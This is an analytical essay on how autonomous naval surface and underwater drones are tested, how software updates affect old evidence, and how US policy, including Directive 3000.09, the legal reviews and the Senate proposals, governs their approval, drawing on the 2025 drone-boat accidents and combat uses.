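To validate a simulator, engineers run the same manoeuvre in the simulator and at sea, then compare the results. They should use the vehicle's actual software in both and write down the simulator's prediction before the sea trial. Otherwise they may adjust the simulator to match existing recordings without improving its predictions of new trials.

A simulator can match the real vehicle's average and still be dangerously wrong. For example, the simulated and real vehicles might both take 60 metres to stop on average, but with a standard deviation of 5 metres in simulation and 15 metres in reality. If the distances follow a bell curve, the simulator predicts that about one stop in 30,000 will take more than 80 metres, while the real rate is about one in 11. The guidebook therefore tells testers to compare the variation in the results as well as the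 average.

Agreement between simulation and sea trials in calm water is weak evidence that they will agree in rough water, because some forces are too small to notice until the waves grow. The steady push of waves on a vessel rises roughly with the square of their height, if their length stays the same. A push of 50 newtons in quarter-metre waves, easily lost among measurement errors, becomes 5,000 newtons in waves of two and a half metres. A simulator that omits this force could match every calm-water trial and still show the vessel holding a course in rough water that the real one can't hold.

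Rough water also adds bubbles and noise that interfere with sonar, and throws a surface vessel's antennas about. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) reports that the US Navy's speed and range requirements for its medium surface vessels applied in sea state four, with waves of up to about eight feet. Testers who had data only from sea states one to three could use the simulator to predict behaviour in sea state four, but the prediction would be unconfirmed until they checked it at sea.

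The simulator also has to reproduce the behaviour at sea that the claim depends on. It may predict a single vehicle's path very well and still underestimate how closely a group crowds together, as happened with the cloakroom robots.

### What a software update does to old evidence

After an update, engineers do regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check that the update hasn't broken anything. The version of Directive 3000.09 in force in 2018, which Tate and Sparrow quote, required this testing after any change that followed initial operational testing. Testers also had to examine each new or revised operating state, and some changes could require new operational trials of the whole system.

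The amount of retesting should depend on what changed and what else relies on it. If engineers have isolated the critical code, a change to a minor part needs only limited tests, according to the guidebook. A reasonable scheme might look like this:

| Change | Old evidence now in doubt | Least that testers should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Format of maintenance logs | Very little, if the code is isolated | Automated regression tests |
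| Route planner | Collision avoidance, and which ships the vehicle will meet | Simulation, tests on the real computer and some sea trials |
| Retrained recogniser | Every measured error rate | The full hidden test set, then sea trials with known ships |
| Permission timer or release logic | Every claim about control of the weapon | The proofs, then every step up to inert weapons |
| New way for vehicles to share tasks | Every claim about the group | Simulation of the group, then trials with several vehicles |

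Even isolated code can face different operating conditions after a change elsewhere in the system. For example, a new planner that takes the vehicle through a busy channel will expose the recogniser to more ferries, so a larger share of its alarms may be false even though its code is unchanged.

Retraining needs particular care because, according to the Department of Defense's manual, training on the same data can produce a different model each time. Even adding a few training recordings therefore produces a new recogniser, which may make mistakes the old one didn't.

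Replaying old sensor recordings is an inexpensive way to test a new recogniser, but it works poorly for a planner. If the new planner turns left where the old one turned right, the rest of the recording still contains what the vehicle heard after turning right. Engineers therefore need a simulator that responds to the new planner's choices.

Groups raise a further problem because some vehicles may be at sea when an update comes out. Six vehicles can carry two software versions in 64 combinations. Testers must either try mixed groups or forbid them, especially if the vehicles divide tasks by each making the same calculation. The manual also calls for a way to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. Doing so is safe only if the earlier version still suits the current equipment and enemy.

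### Is this too slow for a war?

If an enemy changes its jamming every six weeks and a full retest takes ten weeks, a navy that waits for the retest will always send out software designed for jamming the enemy has since changed. Delay can also lead to deaths, since commanders may have to send crewed ships instead. The Maritime Executive contrasts the decade that major weapons programmes routinely take with a plan to field surface vessels within months.

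Some of the strongest advocates of speed want the fleet to test more at sea. *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, proposes putting early prototypes into operationally realistic tests and improving them through use. It aims for the Royal Navy's equipment to evolve faster than an enemy can counter it. TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* quotes an American official who wants to reward companies for performance at sea as well as for development. The Maritime Executive adds that vessels working repeatedly alongside the fleet can teach commanders how to use them when communications fail, which an endurance run can't teach.

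The Department of Defense responds to criticism of slowness with continuous testing and staged release. Automated tests can run overnight after each change, while other teams work with real computers and stand-in vehicles. With task-based certification, a navy can release an update for unarmed tasks first. Testing continues after the vehicles enter service because, according to the guidebook, complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare.

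This answers the objection well for navigation, searching and communications. It is less convincing for decisions to attack, because the mistakes to learn from in service could include sinking a ferry. A partial solution is to send unarmed vehicles on patrol with the full software and have them record every attack they would have requested. These patrols would provide evidence about false alarms in real traffic at little risk, although the vehicles might meet few genuine targets.

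According to the guidebook, contracts and current policy don't always support continuous testing, which also becomes harder as systems grow. More computers can shorten the simulation stage, but sea trials that require a storm still have to wait for one.

Designers can save time by keeping the permission timer and the stop-order software small and separate, because most of the evidence for them then stays valid when the rest of the software is updated. After each update, testers would still have to confirm that a heavier load on the computer hasn't delayed either one.

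## What have trials and combat use shown so far?

Trials and combat have shown that uncrewed boats can make long voyages, avoid other ships and hit targets that people chose. They have shown much less about whether a group of vehicles can divide up an attack by itself, spare civilian ships or stop if the attack is cancelled late. Public accounts often leave out how much the software decided. Some of the most useful details come from two accidents that the US Navy declined to discuss.

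### The accidents of 2025

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. Officials were still trying to fix a software fault when a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reports that the boats came from two rival American manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The BlackSea boat was a 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

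Weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers reached the captain, who declined medical treatment.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Typically, the onboard systems run the engine and steering, while the autonomy software sets the boat's course. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats.

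The videos are strong evidence that the collision happened, but the explanation comes from one anonymous person. The paused contract doesn't show that L3Harris's software caused either accident. L3Harris says it stands behind the safety of its product, and the DIU declined to comment on the contract.

In April 2025, three months before the collision, the Navy's drone-boat office announced a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's vessels, calling the demonstration "a major step forward". That may have been fair, but BlackSea was already building dozens of GARCs a month, so any fault that took three months to find could have reached about a hundred boats.

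### Which tests would have caught them?

Reuters does not report why the second boat failed to avoid the first. At least four explanations fit the account, and each requires a different test.

| Possible cause | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| The moving boat didn't detect the stopped one | Runs towards an inflatable dummy, at gradually higher speeds |
| It detected the boat but expected it to keep moving | Simulations in which another boat stops without warning |
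| The autonomy software ordered a turn, but the order never reached the steering | Tests ashore on the real computers, with the connection between them cut |
| The operators were busy with the stalled boat and didn't stop the other | Rehearsals in which a boat stalls without the operators expecting it |

Timing could produce the second of these faults. Suppose the boats send each other a status report every five seconds, and the software treats a boat as lost after three missed reports. The software can then take 15 seconds to react to a boat whose computer has frozen. Saronic's Corsair has a top speed of 35 knots, or 18 metres a second, so a Corsair following 200 metres behind at that speed would hit the stalled boat after 11 seconds. A simulator could reveal this problem before either boat entered the water.

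Requiring all the other boats to stop if one stalled during the trial would have helped with any of the four causes. In combat, an enemy could exploit such a rule by disabling a single boat, but in a test it only causes delay.

The towing accident was probably easier to prevent. System-Theoretic Process Analysis would lead engineers to consider an order to accelerate while the boat is under tow. They could then put the boat on a trailer, set it up for towing, restart the external software, cut and restore the connection, and replay old commands. The engine should stay off throughout. Restoring the connection is especially important to test because a queued command may take effect when the link returns.

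Engineers could also use a model checker to prove that the engine is off whenever the boat is under tow. The proof would depend on the crew entering the tow in the software, which they might forget to do when tired. A physical switch that disconnects the engine before anyone attaches a line is therefore a better safeguard than a software setting.

If the account of broken communication is right, the boat and the autonomy software could each have passed its own manufacturer's tests, and the fault would have appeared only when engineers joined the two. A navy that buys boats and software from different companies has to make someone responsible for testing them together, and for retesting them whenever either company issues an update.

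### A live-fire exercise and a strike on a port

A year after the collision, a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise. On 17 July 2026, forces at the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise sank two retired American warships off Hawaii, and the GARC targeted one of them, the former USS Peleliu. Barrett (2026) writes in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that operators can drive the boat manually or give it a target to follow by radar, and can control several boats individually or as a swarm. The article does not specify which mode the operators used, what the boat fired or how many GARCs took part.

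Whichever mode was used, people had chosen the target weeks beforehand. An empty 250-metre hulk in a closed range is about the easiest target a navy can provide. The exercise is good evidence that a crew can use a weapon from a very small uncrewed boat, but it provides almost no evidence about whether software could find the right ship in traffic.

Following a target by radar involves some autonomy, and testers could learn a lot from it. A radar echo doesn't identify a ship, so the boat may start following the wrong one when two pass close together. In a harder trial, a second vessel would cross the target's path many times, and testers would count how often the boat switched to following it. The officer who commands the GARC unit seems realistic about how much remains to be learned, and told The Wall Street Journal in June that "we don't even know where we're going to take it yet".

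Five days before the exercise, on 12 July, American forces had used armed drone boats in combat for the first time, when three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) describes the Corsair as a 24-foot boat with a range of more than 1,000 nautical miles. The Navy had been testing it for about two years.

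US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, released a 25-second video. According to D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time*, it combines pictures from an aerial drone with film from one of the boats. It shows the three boats approaching the base and exploding on impact. According to Blenkin (2026), in *Saronic pitches Corsair USV to the ADF*, they converged on a section of jetty where an Iranian midget submarine sat under a ship lift. Blenkin first says the boats destroyed the submarine, but later notes that the video is too short to show the extent of the damage.

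In its statement, Central Command did not say how the boats were steered. D'Urso writes that they approached "independently", which could mean without operators or on separate courses. Either a remote pilot or guidance software could use an onboard camera. In either case, the target was a fixed place that people had selected, so the strike does not show that the boats could select targets themselves.

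The statement also omits how many boats set out, and the video would look the same whether three or ten did. If only three set out, three hits in three attempts support a success rate of at least 37 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, assuming the attempts were independent. If ten set out and seven broke down on the way, the rate was 30 per cent.

### Chasing a boat that doesn't cooperate

The Watcher trial comes closer to testing the decisions an armed boat would need to make. The American shipbuilder HII and its partner MetalCraft Marine delivered two of these small interceptors in December 2025 for testing for the US Marine Corps. According to the DIU's summary in Naval Today's *HII’s Watcher USV completes US Marine Corps test program* (2026), the trial showed that the boat was suited to crossing hundreds of miles of contested water autonomously, waiting in an assigned area while watching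 for threats, and sprinting to intercept a manoeuvring, uncooperative vessel.

Intercepting an uncooperative vessel is harder than following a planned route, because the software has to keep adjusting course as the other vessel moves. The trials also included government-led assessments of autonomy, which are more trustworthy than a company's own demonstration. Seapower Magazine's *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy* (2026), a press release, announces that the DIU officially recognised the project as complete.

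HII reports that the boats met the programme's main technical objectives, but the published summary has no numbers. It omits how many interceptions the boats attempted, how often a person took over, and whether a person or the software decided which vessel to chase. Ten successes in ten attempts, for example, would support a success rate of at least 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The boats also operated in "degraded environments", which might mean anything from a jammed satellite link to bad weather.

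Cooperation between boats is also missing from the summary of results. When the DIU first invited companies to apply in January 2024, it asked for interceptors that could work in cohesive groups, and HII says its control system is designed to support "collaborative behaviors." With two boats available, testers could at least have checked whether both would chase the same vessel when there were two to intercept.

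Unarmed patrols by the Watcher in busy water could also provide evidence about target recognition. If the software chooses which boat to chase, testers can count each chase after a harmless fishing boat as a false alarm.

### Thirty vessels and a first deployment

The Navy's September 2026 order for 30 medium vessels followed trials of perception, collision avoidance and endurance. Collision avoidance is a form of autonomy that any uncrewed ship needs, but the software can usually steer around a contact without knowing exactly what it is, so a vessel's success at avoiding ships is weak evidence that it can identify them. If the software mistakes a ferry for a frigate, it will still avoid the ferry, but the same mistake by a weapon could kill everyone on board.

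The Navy plans to receive the first vessels by the end of September 2027. It asked companies for proposals for a second phase, on integration and testing, six days before it announced the order. This sequence makes sense if the vessels begin with unarmed work, but the Navy can't learn from the first phase how they will behave with any equipment it adds later. Naval Today quotes the Chief of Naval Operations as saying the programme is about "moving beyond experimentation". The evidence for this is stronger for the hulls and navigation than for any future weapon.

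Even the dates of these trials are unclear. An essay that The Maritime Executive published on 29 November describes the demonstrations as due to finish the following month, two months after the Navy announced that this phase of testing was complete. The essay may have been out of date.

Seahawk, an older vessel, made the first deployment with an aircraft carrier. Leidos, an American defence company, delivered the 145-ton prototype in 2021. The Navy moved it from an experimental role to the operational fleet in April 2026 (photograph by Eshleman, 2026, in *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*). On 14 October the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, revealed that it had deployed with the USS Theodore Roosevelt's strike group.

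Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) reports that the strike group left San Diego in late September. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) gives the date as 8 October and adds that Seahawk was unarmed when Leidos delivered it. The Navy has not released Seahawk's current configuration. Cao invited the audience to "Imagine having more guns out there", but that does not confirm that Seahawk carries any. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, written before the group sailed, quotes Bradley Martin of RAND, a research institute, who thought the Navy was probably not ready to have the vessel deliver weapons.

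Leidos makes several claims about Seahawk that bear on control:

- **Collision rules.** The vessel follows the international regulations and avoids hazards.
- **Keep-out zones.** It steers around areas that operators have marked as forbidden.
- **Backup links.** Operators keep control through other communication paths if the main one fails.
- **Navigation without GPS.** It has followed a series of waypoints without satellite positioning, and was still on track when it started using GPS again.

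These are the right abilities to test, but the published claims are hard to interpret without distances and durations. If Seahawk's position drifted by 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, it would be off by about 90 metres after 10 nautical miles, which the company could truthfully describe as staying on track, but by 4.6 kilometres after 500 nautical miles. Similarly, switching to a backup link shows what happens when one connection fails, but not what the vessel does when all of them fail.

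The deployment could still produce much better evidence than the trials, because it will last for months and the fleet will decide where the vessel goes. Martin expects the Navy to learn how reliably it can communicate with Seahawk and whether the vessel should stay close to the other ships or operate beyond the horizon. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute points out that Seahawk is slower than the carrier and may need refuelling more often than the other ships. In September the destroyer USS Chafee practised refuelling Seahawk at sea.

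However, the Navy did not answer when Breaking Defense asked what it wanted to test. It had already sent four uncrewed ships to the western Pacific in 2023, so outsiders can reasonably ask what this voyage will add. Seapower Magazine's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), another press release, treats Seahawk's presence in the group as a milestone in itself. It is a milestone for the Navy's organisation, but a record of failures, interventions and lost contacts would be more useful for judging the software.

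### What Ukraine's sea drones show

Ukraine has by far the most combat experience with drone boats. In 2025, Reuters credited Ukraine's boats with having "effectively neutralized" Russia's Black Sea Fleet and described them as primarily remote-controlled. They cost about $250,000 each, compared with up to a few million dollars for the autonomous speedboats the United States wanted.

Ukrainian forces have often used several boats together. In October 2022 they attacked Sevastopol with a group of boats and aerial drones, and in February 2024 several boats sank the missile corvette Ivanovets. These attacks show that cheap boats can overcome a warship's defences and that a navy can accept losing some of them. Human pilots steered the boats and could talk to one another, so the attacks are not evidence that software can coordinate an attack.

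The difference between piloted and autonomous weapons matters when people cite Ukraine's success as a reason to buy autonomous swarms. A pilot who sees a ferry through the camera can turn away, so if few attacks on the wrong ship have been reported, that reflects the pilots' judgment. A navy that replaces the pilots with software can't assume the same result and would need evidence about the software's own mistakes.

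Ukraine's experience gives a good reason for wanting more autonomy. Pilots need a video link, and many of the boats have relied on the Starlink satellite network. When Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the entire front. Such an outage is a common-cause failure, because every piloted boat that depends on the network loses its pilot at once. This kind of piloting also doesn't work in deep water, because a usable video stream needs about a thousand times the data rate of a 15-kilometre acoustic link.

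The public record is also selective. Ukraine publishes footage of boats that hit something, while boats that sink, get lost or turn back rarely appear. One exception was a boat that Russian forces photographed after it washed ashore near Sevastopol in September 2022.

One sign of change since the Reuters report came in October 2025, when Ukraine's security service, the SBU, presented newer boats with what it called AI-assisted targeting to distinguish friend from foe. This could mean anything from highlighting a ship on the pilot's screen to choosing which ship to attack, and the SBU did not publish an error rate. Blenkin reports that another Ukrainian sea drone sank a Russian patrol ship in July 2026, but the ship was docked at Gelendzhik, so the attack did not require software that could find a moving target.

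Ukraine has also attacked under water. In December 2025 the SBU announced that an underwater drone called Sub Sea Baby had hit a Russian Kilo-class submarine in port at Novorossiysk. Russia's Black Sea Fleet denied any damage. Satellite pictures showed damage to the quay near the submarine's stern, which supports the claim of an explosion but doesn't show whether the submarine was damaged.

The SBU hasn't explained how it guided the drone. If the drone was fully submerged and had no cable, it must have navigated the last stretch by itself, because radio could not have reached it. That would be notable in a defended harbour. But the submarine was moored in a known place, so an operator could have selected it before launch, as at Bandar Abbas. The attack is therefore better evidence of underwater navigation than of target recognition.

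### Trials under water and outside the United States

Other undersea trials vary greatly in how much an outsider can check. The grades here apply to the evidence about autonomy and control, not the quality of the vehicles.

| Trial or operation | Main public source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NATO submarine-tracking experiments, from the early 2010s | Scientific papers with methods and results | Good for cooperation, none for weapons |
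| Chinese attack on a dummy submarine, 2010 | Paper by the researchers, published in 2021 | Fair for what they tried, poor for reliability |
| British Excalibur, 2025 | Royal Navy announcements | Fair for remote control, poor for autonomy |
| Australian Ghost Shark | Government and company announcements | Poor |
| American mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Remarks by the acting Navy secretary | Poor |
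| North Korean Haeil, 2023 | State media | Very poor |

The Chinese test is the most relevant to autonomous weapons. In a paper, researchers at Harbin Engineering University described a UUV that patrolled a set route, detected sounds from a dummy submarine, classified them and fired an unarmed torpedo at the source. The South China Morning Post reported in 2021 that the vehicle did this without human help. If so, it would have met the American definition of an autonomous weapon system, except that its torpedo had no warhead.

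Developers have an interest in reporting a success, and one hit in one attempt would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5 per cent. A dummy that makes the expected noise in a planned location is also much easier to recognise than a real submarine trying to hide. The paper suggested that such vehicles might later patrol in groups, but the test used one. The paper was published 11 years after the test, so more recent tests could easily have taken place in secret. China displayed large UUVs at a military parade in September 2025, which shows that it has built them but not how they perform.

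NATO's research centre at La Spezia has published much stronger evidence about cooperation. In its experiments, a sound source sends out pulses, and UUVs towing lines of underwater microphones listen for echoes. The vehicles exchange contacts through acoustic modems and adjust their own headings to track the target better. Some trials took place during naval exercises with real submarines, while others used a device that imitates a submarine's echo. The centre typically used only two UUVs at a time, but independent researchers can examine its methods, and the trials included the slow links and false echoes that many simulations leave out.

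During a 2025 exercise, operators in Australia controlled Britain's Excalibur, a 12-metre experimental submarine, while it was in British waters more than 10,000 miles away. This suggests that an operator need not be nearby, but the vehicle would still have needed a working link at both ends. The exercise doesn't show what Excalibur would do after several days without a link.

Australia has gone further towards buying a fleet. In September 2025 its government announced a A$1.7 billion contract with the American firm Anduril for dozens of Ghost Sharks, large UUVs for surveillance and strike. The announcement shows the government's confidence in the vehicle but gives outsiders little evidence that it works. Australia is also hosting a trial of two Corsairs, which according to Saronic had sailed more than 2,800 nautical miles between January and mid-July 2026. That is roughly 100 nautical miles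 a week for the pair, so at 10 knots each boat would have been under way for only about five hours a week.

North Korean state media claimed in 2023 that a nuclear-capable underwater drone had cruised for more than 59 hours before detonating a test warhead. South Korea's military judged that the claim was probably exaggerated or fabricated. Without independent tracking data, the claim isn't useful evidence of the drone's endurance, let alone its control.

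The American mine clearance may have produced the most useful undersea data. The Maritime Executive reports Cao as saying that the Navy used UUVs to clear the Strait of Hormuz without exposing its minehunting ships and crews to Iranian attack. Cao did not say how many vehicles it used or how autonomous they were. Minehunting software has to distinguish mines from rocks and wreckage, which is a form of target recognition in real, cluttered water. Mistaking a rock for a mine usually wastes only time or an explosive charge, so the Navy could have collected many false alarms at little risk. If it recorded them by type of object, depth and water conditions, the records would make a far better test set than a test range could provide, though they would still not show how well a vehicle can recognise ships.

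## Who approves such a weapon, and on what evidence?

In the United States, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the weapon is exempt. Before development, they judge a design and a set of plans. Before fielding, they judge test results and a completed legal review. No public document sets a rate of mistaken attacks above which they should refuse approval. Other governments publish less about who decides.

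### Two reviews

The Department of Defense set out the current process in the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. Three officials conduct the first review: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest military officer. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises the reviewers.

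| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrations show that equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on time and area | The design keeps attacks within them | Not listed separately |
| Risk to ships and people who are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | Not listed separately |
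| Failures, tampering and hacking | The design makes them unlikely and limits the harm | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes in conditions |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correcting faults | Not listed separately | Testers have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
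| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Only the first review explicitly includes a check on the risk to bystanders, and at that stage officials have little more than a design to examine. By the second review, the navy should have tested its recogniser on real ferries and fishing boats, so officials could learn far more by checking the risk again. They probably do, since the general policy requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. But a hurried official could complete the second review's checklist without seeing an error rate for civilian ships.

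The directive does not specify how safe a weapon must be. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never attacking. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, but the department does not appear to have published any. If a recogniser flagged none of 4,000 civilian ships as a target in a test, officials could either approve or reject the weapon on that evidence and still be following the policy.

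A single threshold would not suit all waters. The officials could instead require each programme to state at the first review its own threshold and the waters it applies to, and then check that threshold at the second. The directive does not prevent this.

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Moving an armed UUV from open ocean to a busy strait would presumably qualify. Retraining its recogniser might, but the directive does not define "substantially". The list does not include the number of vehicles, so a navy with approval for a group of six could arguably send out twenty with the same software without new reviews, even though group size affects crowding, message delays and duplicated tasks.

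### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and engage equipment rather than people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by engaging equipment
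- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is worded more loosely than the one for defending crews. A supervised weapon that protects sailors is exempt only for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but the exemption for protecting drones has neither restriction. For example, a gun on a drone boat that can engage approaching boats while a distant supervisor watches might escape senior review, even though those boats could have crews. A boat is equipment even with people in it, and older editions of the Pentagon's dictionary list ships as an example of "materiel", the word the directive uses for the targets.

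The exemption depends on supervision, and a weapon that keeps attacking after its link fails is no longer supervised. The department could exempt supervised weapons only if they hold fire when the link fails.

The armed services largely decide for themselves which weapons need approval. A service must submit any weapon that needs it, and the working group advises on whether a weapon does if the service asks. Department guidance should require officials who decide a weapon is exempt to record that decision before formal development and again before fielding, so that auditors have a good place to start.

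Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and legal review. Commanders must get approval before they use one in a way the exemption doesn't cover, such as using a supervised defensive gun to seek out and attack targets.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior approvals, and the checklists that go with them, in "cases of urgent military need" if the vice chairman or any of the under secretaries involved requests it. Separate sections of the directive still require testing and legal review, so the weapon should go through both, but no senior panel has to look at the results. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require anyone to announce it.

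### Mines and experiments

The directive does not cover mines, and it does not define the term. The Pentagon's dictionary has described a naval mine as an explosive device laid in the water to damage or sink ships, or to deter them from entering an area. That description clearly covers a contact mine on a chain but not a UUV that patrols for a week. It is less clear whether it covers a UUV that swims to a strait, settles on the seabed for a month and releases a torpedo when its software recognises a submarine. Its developers could avoid both senior reviews by calling it a mine rather than a vehicle. The question is a practical one because the US Navy has worked on Hammerhead, a successor to the CAPTOR torpedo mine.

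The exclusion of mines is reasonable for a device that stays in place and explodes on contact, and mines have their own law and policy. It makes much less sense once a mine can move or choose among passing ships. A rule covering every mine with recognition software would be too broad, because many modern mines analyse a ship's sound and magnetism. A narrower rule could cover any mine that moves under its own power once laid, or releases a weapon that does. That rule would require review of CAPTOR and Hammerhead but not of an ordinary bottom mine.

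The other gap comes at the start of a project, because the first senior review is required only before formal development. For a major programme, that stage begins at Milestone B, the decision to begin engineering the weapon for production, and for other programmes it begins after a preliminary design review. Research, early prototypes and many field experiments come earlier. The second review is required before fielding, which means operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A navy could therefore fire a prototype autonomous weapon at a hulk in an exercise before either review. CLAWS began as a research project in 2018, and the Navy has not said publicly whether it has been through a review since.

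It makes sense to let experiments come first, because reviewers would have nothing to judge before anyone had tested the idea. The directive's general requirements on design and testing apply from the beginning, and a prototype that goes into combat counts as fielded, however the navy bought it. But starting reviews late gives reviewers less influence over the design. By the first review, engineers may have spent years on a vehicle that cannot receive a stop order when submerged, and officials will be under pressure to accept it. A short, early check on lost-contact behaviour alone would be inexpensive and would come before the expensive decisions.

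### The legal review and the torpedo rule of 1907

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each country that has joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Russia, China, Britain and Ukraine have joined. The United States has not, but its own rules require a review whenever the military acquires or modifies a weapon.

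American lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, whether it is designed to cause needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. An armed UUV would probably pass. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody can aim it at a lawful target, and a UUV can be aimed well enough in water that contains only enemy warships. A favourable review therefore shows only that the weapon has some lawful use. The commander decides whether sending it into a particular strait at a particular time would be lawful.

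A commander who sends an autonomous weapon relies on its software to tell a ferry from a frigate, and needs to know how often it gets this wrong. Lawyers can help by attaching conditions to their approval, but they need the software's error rates to do this, and a brochure is not enough. For example, if most of the software's alarms would be right in closed water but wrong in open shipping lanes, a lawyer could clear the weapon for closed water only.

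The 1907 Hague Convention VIII is more specific than any of this. It bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after a miss, limits drifting mines, and requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. These are design requirements, so they do not depend on the judgment of whoever fires the weapon. A tester can check the torpedo rule by running an inert torpedo past a target and seeing whether it makes itself safe.

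The treaty binds the parties to a war only if all of them have joined, and Russia never did. It is also hard to say when a weapon that searches for its target has "missed". A straight-running torpedo misses once, but a homing torpedo can turn and try again, and a waiting UUV may never have had a target to miss. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of naval law by a group of experts, instead requires torpedoes to sink or become harmless when they have completed their run. That wording suits an autonomous vehicle better, if someone fixes the length of the run beforehand.

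The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. Directive 3000.09 leaves the time limit to the commander, which may be unavoidable for vehicles that need days to reach their area. Still, a rule that every armed vehicle must become harmless without being sent a message would have a precedent in the 1907 convention and would be easy to test.

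### The rewrite that has not appeared

President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum ordering the update, on 5 June 2026, which made the new directive due by 3 September. It had not appeared publicly by early December, so nobody outside government can tell what it will require of testers. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress could learn of a new version before the public does.

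In the memorandum, the White House ordered officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and also required "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, to be published only "where appropriate". A separate plan for computing resources should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

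The memorandum requires all AI adopted by the national security agencies to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A literal reading would rule out an armed UUV that nobody can reach for five days. Officials are unlikely to read it that way. They could say that a commander takes the corrective action beforehand by setting a timer, but then almost any weapon with a clock would count as controllable. The rewritten directive should specify which reading applies.

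The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This mostly helps a navy, since a builder could not quietly update a vehicle's software after testing. But if the builder's engineers control the emergency stop during sea trials, the navy has to take over that control before the vehicle enters service, and should then test the stop again.

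CSIS points out that the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, with a review every year. This will help the policy keep up with the technology, but a weapon may take several years to get from its first senior review to its second, and the required evidence could change more than once in that time. Each approval should therefore record which version of the directive applied.

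In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also raised the possibility that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that a host country would restrict American access to its bases or airspace.

### What Congress proposed

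In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text would write the existing review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. The committee also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them. The bill's main requirements raise some difficult questions when applied to undersea vehicles.

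| Senate requirement | Difficulty for an armed UUV |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the weapon | Nobody can watch a vehicle that is deep and out of range |
| People can intervene or end an attack | An order may not arrive, so a timer would have to count as a way to end it |
| Fail-safes allow manual control | Nobody is aboard to take over |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | An acoustic link carries a few lines of text at best |
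| The weapon keeps records of its target data and logic | The record may sink or explode with the vehicle |

If courts or officials took the first four of the Senate's rules literally, the rules would prohibit sending an armed UUV out of contact with permission to attack. If they accepted timers and expiring orders, the rules would allow it and require good engineering. To meet the record-keeping rule, a vehicle that carries a separate weapon can return with its log, while an explosive boat could transmit the reasons for the attack before impact if its link works.

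The committee also proposed what may be its most useful idea, an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The two drone-boat accidents of 2025 are obvious candidates. A builder that read an honest account of the collision could check its own boats for the same fault. The repository would work much better if a company could report a near miss without risking its next contract.

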